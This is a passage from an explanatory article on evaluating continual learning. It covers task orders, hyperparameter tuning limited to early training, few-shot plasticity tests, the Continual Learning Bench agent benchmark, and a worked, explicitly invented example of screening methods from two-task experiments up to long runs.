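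EDGE is more useful for finding bad cases than for estimating an average, because its orders are deliberately unrepresentative. Random orders work for estimating the average, but three are too few. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, guarantees an estimate within 10 points from 185 random orders, however many orders are possible, and fewer are enough when results vary little. Lai and colleagues calculate that 100 classes could require about 20,000 orders for the same precision, which is far too pessimistic. With the standard deviation of 5.6 points that Nag and colleagues found for one replay method, three orders give a standard error of about 3.2 points and 31 give about 1. When comparing two methods, running both on the same orders and averaging the differences also helps, since an order that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

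### Changing how often tasks return

A test may exaggerate forgetting if no task is repeated, or hide it if every task is repeated regularly. The best solution is to train on the same examples in several schedules, as Erden did with handwritten digits. Each task needs the same total amount of training in every schedule, or extra practice could explain differences in forgetting.

A test just before a task returns measures what the network retained, while a test just after the network retrains on it also measures what it relearned. Every schedule should include some tasks that never return, because a network that does well on regularly repeated tasks may still lose those it never trains on again.

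### Choosing settings without seeing the future

Most methods have settings, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. Experimenters often choose them by running the whole task sequence with many combinations and reporting the best result. But this uses information that a developer wouldn't have. A penalty that works well over 100 tasks may be too weak for 1,000, and someone deploying a system can't test different settings on its future tasks in advance.

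In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024) allowed tuning only on the first part of an agent's life, then fixed the settings and ran the agent from the beginning for its full lifetime. Two of their tests used DQN, an algorithm that learns how much reward to expect from each action. In one, an agent catches falling objects, and two parts of its view swap places every 10,000 steps. In the other, it balances a pole on a cart, and the environment never changes. Each run lasted 10 million steps, but tuning could use only the first 100,000.

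The tuned agents learned quickly, then performed much worse after tuning had ended. Choosing settings by average performance, performance near the end of the tuning period or the worst run didn't help enough. Performance improved when Mesbahi and colleagues tuned for longer. In the catching game, tuning on 1% of the run selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on all of it selected 0.0001. Short tuning also tended to select less exploration.

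The same pattern appeared in two other environments. A simulated four-legged robot trained with SAC, another reinforcement learning algorithm, had to walk for the first half of training and run for the second. With settings chosen on the first 1% of training, it learned to walk faster than with standard settings, but learned almost nothing about running. In a grid world where the value of some objects changed every 150,000 steps, agents tuned on 20% of the run also did well at first but poorly by the end, even though tuning had covered both sets of values.

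Techniques for preserving plasticity often helped, but none was best in every environment. A penalty for moving away from the initial weights worked best in the grid world but made the walking robot perform worse. Layer normalization was reliable for balancing the pole but did poorly in the grid world.

*Position* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the same work, reports that all the algorithms did equally well when tuned over the whole lifetime, but that algorithms designed for continual learning did better than standard ones when tuning was limited. Tuning on the full sequence can therefore hide the advantage of a continual learning method, which is that it keeps working when nobody can adjust its settings.

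Mesbahi and colleagues propose tuning on the first few tasks as a way to compare algorithms. It is a poor way to choose settings for actual use, because it repeats the mistake of the two-task experiment and rewards fast early learning. Joshi and colleagues saw a similar problem in language models when they chose settings only by performance on the new task.

A more practical approach is to tune on separate sequences that are long enough to show some of the later damage, then fix the settings before the final test. *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), a study of agents that keep changing their skills, chose its settings on 400 tasks from one benchmark and used them in all twelve combinations of benchmark and learning method. Tuning separately for each of three benchmarks raised a summary score from 72.9 to 73.3 on one and made no difference on the other two. Without enough separate data, an experimenter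 can tune on the first three of 20 tasks and report results only for the other 17.

Every method should get the same tuning budget, since a wider search is more likely to find a lucky setting. Tuning on long runs also takes a lot of compute. The search for the catching game covered up to 960 combinations of settings, with ten runs each. That is up to 960 million steps at 100,000 steps per run, or up to 96 billion at the full length of 10 million steps per run.

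### Testing with a few examples

Accuracy just after training is a weak measure of plasticity, because a network that learns slowly can still reach high accuracy with a full dataset and a long training period. Inamdar and colleagues therefore tested how well networks learn from a few examples. They saved a copy of the network after every task and tested each copy on every task in the sequence, first without further training and then after training on 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples. For a sequence of 20 tasks, this takes 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 tests. Their sequences had 5 to 20 tasks, made from handwritten digits or CIFAR-100 photographs.

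Plasticity was about the same for every method by the usual measure, but the methods differed clearly when the networks were given ten examples of tasks they had not yet learned. EWC did well on the sequence of five tasks and much worse on longer ones. Over 20 tasks, its ability to learn future tasks declined after the first few, while that of naive training and replay improved slightly. *MEAL* found that EWC had difficulty with new tasks in reinforcement learning, and these results show that the same problem can occur in image classification without appearing in ordinary scores.

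After naive training, accuracy on old tasks was often close to guessing. With further training on five examples, it came close to the accuracy of methods that had replayed old data throughout training. The networks improved much more on old tasks than on future ones, so they must have kept some of what they had learned. A few examples at the time of use may therefore replace a lot of replay, but the system then needs labelled examples of the right task whenever it switches, and it has to adapt separately to each task.

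Inamdar and colleagues also propose a score for the speed of adaptation, called SAUCE. It rescales a network's error so that the highest value is 1 and the lowest is 0, plots it against the number of examples, and takes the average height of the curve. Lower scores mean faster adaptation. The table gives three invented networks, with straight lines joining the measurements on each curve.

| | Error with no examples | Error after 5 | Error after 10 | SAUCE |
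|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 50% | 25% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Slow learner | 50% | 45% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Learns almost nothing | 50% | 49% | 49% | 0.25 |

The first two networks start and finish with the same error, and SAUCE correctly separates them. But the third gets the best score because the rescaling removes the size of the improvement, so the score is useful only alongside the errors themselves. This may help explain why replay methods looked worse by SAUCE than by accuracy after a few examples.

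Testing on future tasks also has a practical problem in a long sequence, because fewer of them remain as training goes on. Testing on a fixed set of tasks that are never trained on avoids this, as with Vietnamese, which was tested repeatedly in the multilingual experiment.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these principles to AI agents. Each of its six kinds of work has something hidden that an agent can discover and reuse, such as the layout of a database or the habits of a poker opponent. This hidden structure serves the same purpose as the designed task lists in *AGENTCL*. Two or three experts reviewed each kind of work to check that it was realistic and that experience should help.

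What the benchmark calls a task is a whole sequence of problems, or instances. The sequences contain 12 to 120 instances, 301 in total.

| Work | Instances | Main changes along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | A different shop's data each year |
| Fixing software bugs | 19 | One change of project, after 9 bugs |
| Estimating survival with an invented disease | 20 | Five medical studies, one after another |
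| Answering questions from a database | 40 | One reorganization of the database, after 20 questions |
| Mapping radio transmitters | 90 | More transmitters become active in two steps |
| Playing poker | 120 | Three kinds of opponent, two of which return |

Even the longer sequences contain few changes. The bug-fixing sequence switches software projects only once, so in this respect it resembles a two-task experiment. The poker sequence can test whether the agent remembers an old opponent or has to work out that opponent's strategy again, because an opponent from the first 20 hands returns for hands 51 to 60, and another from hands 21 to 50 returns for the last 25.

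The main measure is gain, the difference between an agent's score with experience and the score of the same agent when it meets each instance without any. The second agent plays the role of a fresh network. To compare different kinds of work, Asawa and colleagues divide by the room for improvement:

normalized gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

This measure of gain has the same form as forward transfer in *Continual World*. If an agent scores 40% without experience and 55% with it, it gains 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, or 25%.

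Total score and gain can rank systems differently, so choosing by total score alone can favor a system that learned less. With the same kind of notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 18.2% and GPT-5.4 gained 7.8%, but GPT-5.4 had the higher normalized score, at 8.0% against 3.5%.

Among the models tested, which date from late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with the full record of its earlier work in the prompt. Asawa and colleagues conclude that this simple approach outperforms dedicated memory systems, but the evidence is strong for only some of those systems. With GPT-5.4, the full record gave a gain of 20.1%, while ACE gave 8.6% and cost over three times as much to run. But Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the relevant ones, gave a gain of 20.2%.

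Longer sequences could also change this ranking. The full record grows with every instance and will eventually not fit in the prompt, and some agents in *No Reset* already did worse with very long histories. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that their sequences are shorter than those in some real uses, and say longer ones would cost more and be harder to validate. They ran all but one system five times on each kind of work, reordering instances only within each stage to keep the planned changes in place.

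They also separate the gain on the first instance after a change, which depends on older knowledge, from the gain on later instances, which can come from recent feedback. GPT-5.4 with the full record had almost no gain on first instances. Its overall gain therefore came mainly from repeated work under the same conditions, and may be a poor guide to how it would perform under frequent changes.

Other new benchmarks are even shorter. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), an agent that acts in a simulated environment completes two basic tasks and then attempts an advanced one that builds on them. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent can use recent experience, but it can't show what happens as experience accumulates.

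### From a two-task screen to a long run

Two-task experiments are still the best place to start, because their results are easy to explain and researchers can rule out methods that fail on two tasks before starting a longer run.

Suppose a team has 20 candidate methods for an image classifier that must learn about 100 tasks. It could proceed in three stages:

1. **Two-task screen.** Train every method on five pairs of tasks, some similar and some not. Reject only those that forget about as much as naive training or can't learn the second task.
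2. **Medium sequence.** Train the remaining methods on 21 tasks in ten orders, with all the reference points. Fit curves to the first 11 tasks and check them on the rest. Add schedules with returning tasks, and test copies of the network on a few examples of unfamiliar tasks.
3. **Long confirmation.** Fix all settings and the criteria for success, then train the best two methods on 101 new tasks in five orders.

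The first stage takes 200 rounds of training, each on one task. If six methods pass and the team also keeps two rejected methods chosen at random, the main runs of the second stage take 1,680 rounds. The third stage takes 1,010, for a total of 2,890. Training all 20 methods on the long sequence would take 10,100. These figures exclude tuning and the reference points. Fast simulation can make the last stage practical, as in *MEAL*, where 100 tasks took about four hours.

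The team can use the two rejected methods to check the screen, because a strict screen could discard methods that improve with practice, such as the fact editor StableEdit. For the same reason, the team shouldn't use the two-task results to rank the methods that pass.

One of the six is H, a regularization method. Before the long run, the team decides that H must lose no more than 30 points on the first task, come within 5 points of a fresh network on new tasks, and have a higher average accuracy than periodic resets that use the same resources. The following results for H are invented.

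| | After 2 tasks | After 21 tasks | After 101 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on task 1, naive training | 30 points | 55 points | 60 points |
| Loss on task 1, H | 2 points | 22 points | 24 points |
| Accuracy on the newest task, H | 90% | 88% | 74% |
| Accuracy on the same task, fresh network | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Average accuracy on all tasks so far, H | 89% | 75% | 60% |
| Average accuracy on all tasks so far, periodic resets | – | 70% | 66% |

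H easily passes the screen. In the medium sequence, it loses 10 points on the first task after six tasks, 16 after 11 and 22 after 21. Only a longer run can show whether forgetting is about to stop. The levelling-off curve predicted a loss of 21.8 points after 21 tasks, which is closer to the result than the power curve's 25.6. But if the true loss after 11 tasks was 15 points rather than 16, the power curve would predict 22.5 after 21 tasks, which also fits, and 58 after 101.

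Forgetting levels off in the long run, so H meets the first criterion, but it fails the other two. Its accuracy on new tasks is 16 points below that of a fresh network, and its average accuracy is lower than with periodic resets. The poor learning may even partly explain the low forgetting, since a network that hardly changes also forgets little. After 21 tasks, the only sign of trouble in the table was a gap of 2 points on the newest task, which is easy to dismiss as noise. The tests with a few examples might have revealed the problem sooner.

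The team could still use H for about 20 tasks at a time and then reset the network. It could also let the old penalties fade, as online EWC does, and return to the medium stage. The revised method would then need a long run on tasks the team hasn't used, because choosing a revision by its results on the same 101 tasks would be tuning on the final test.
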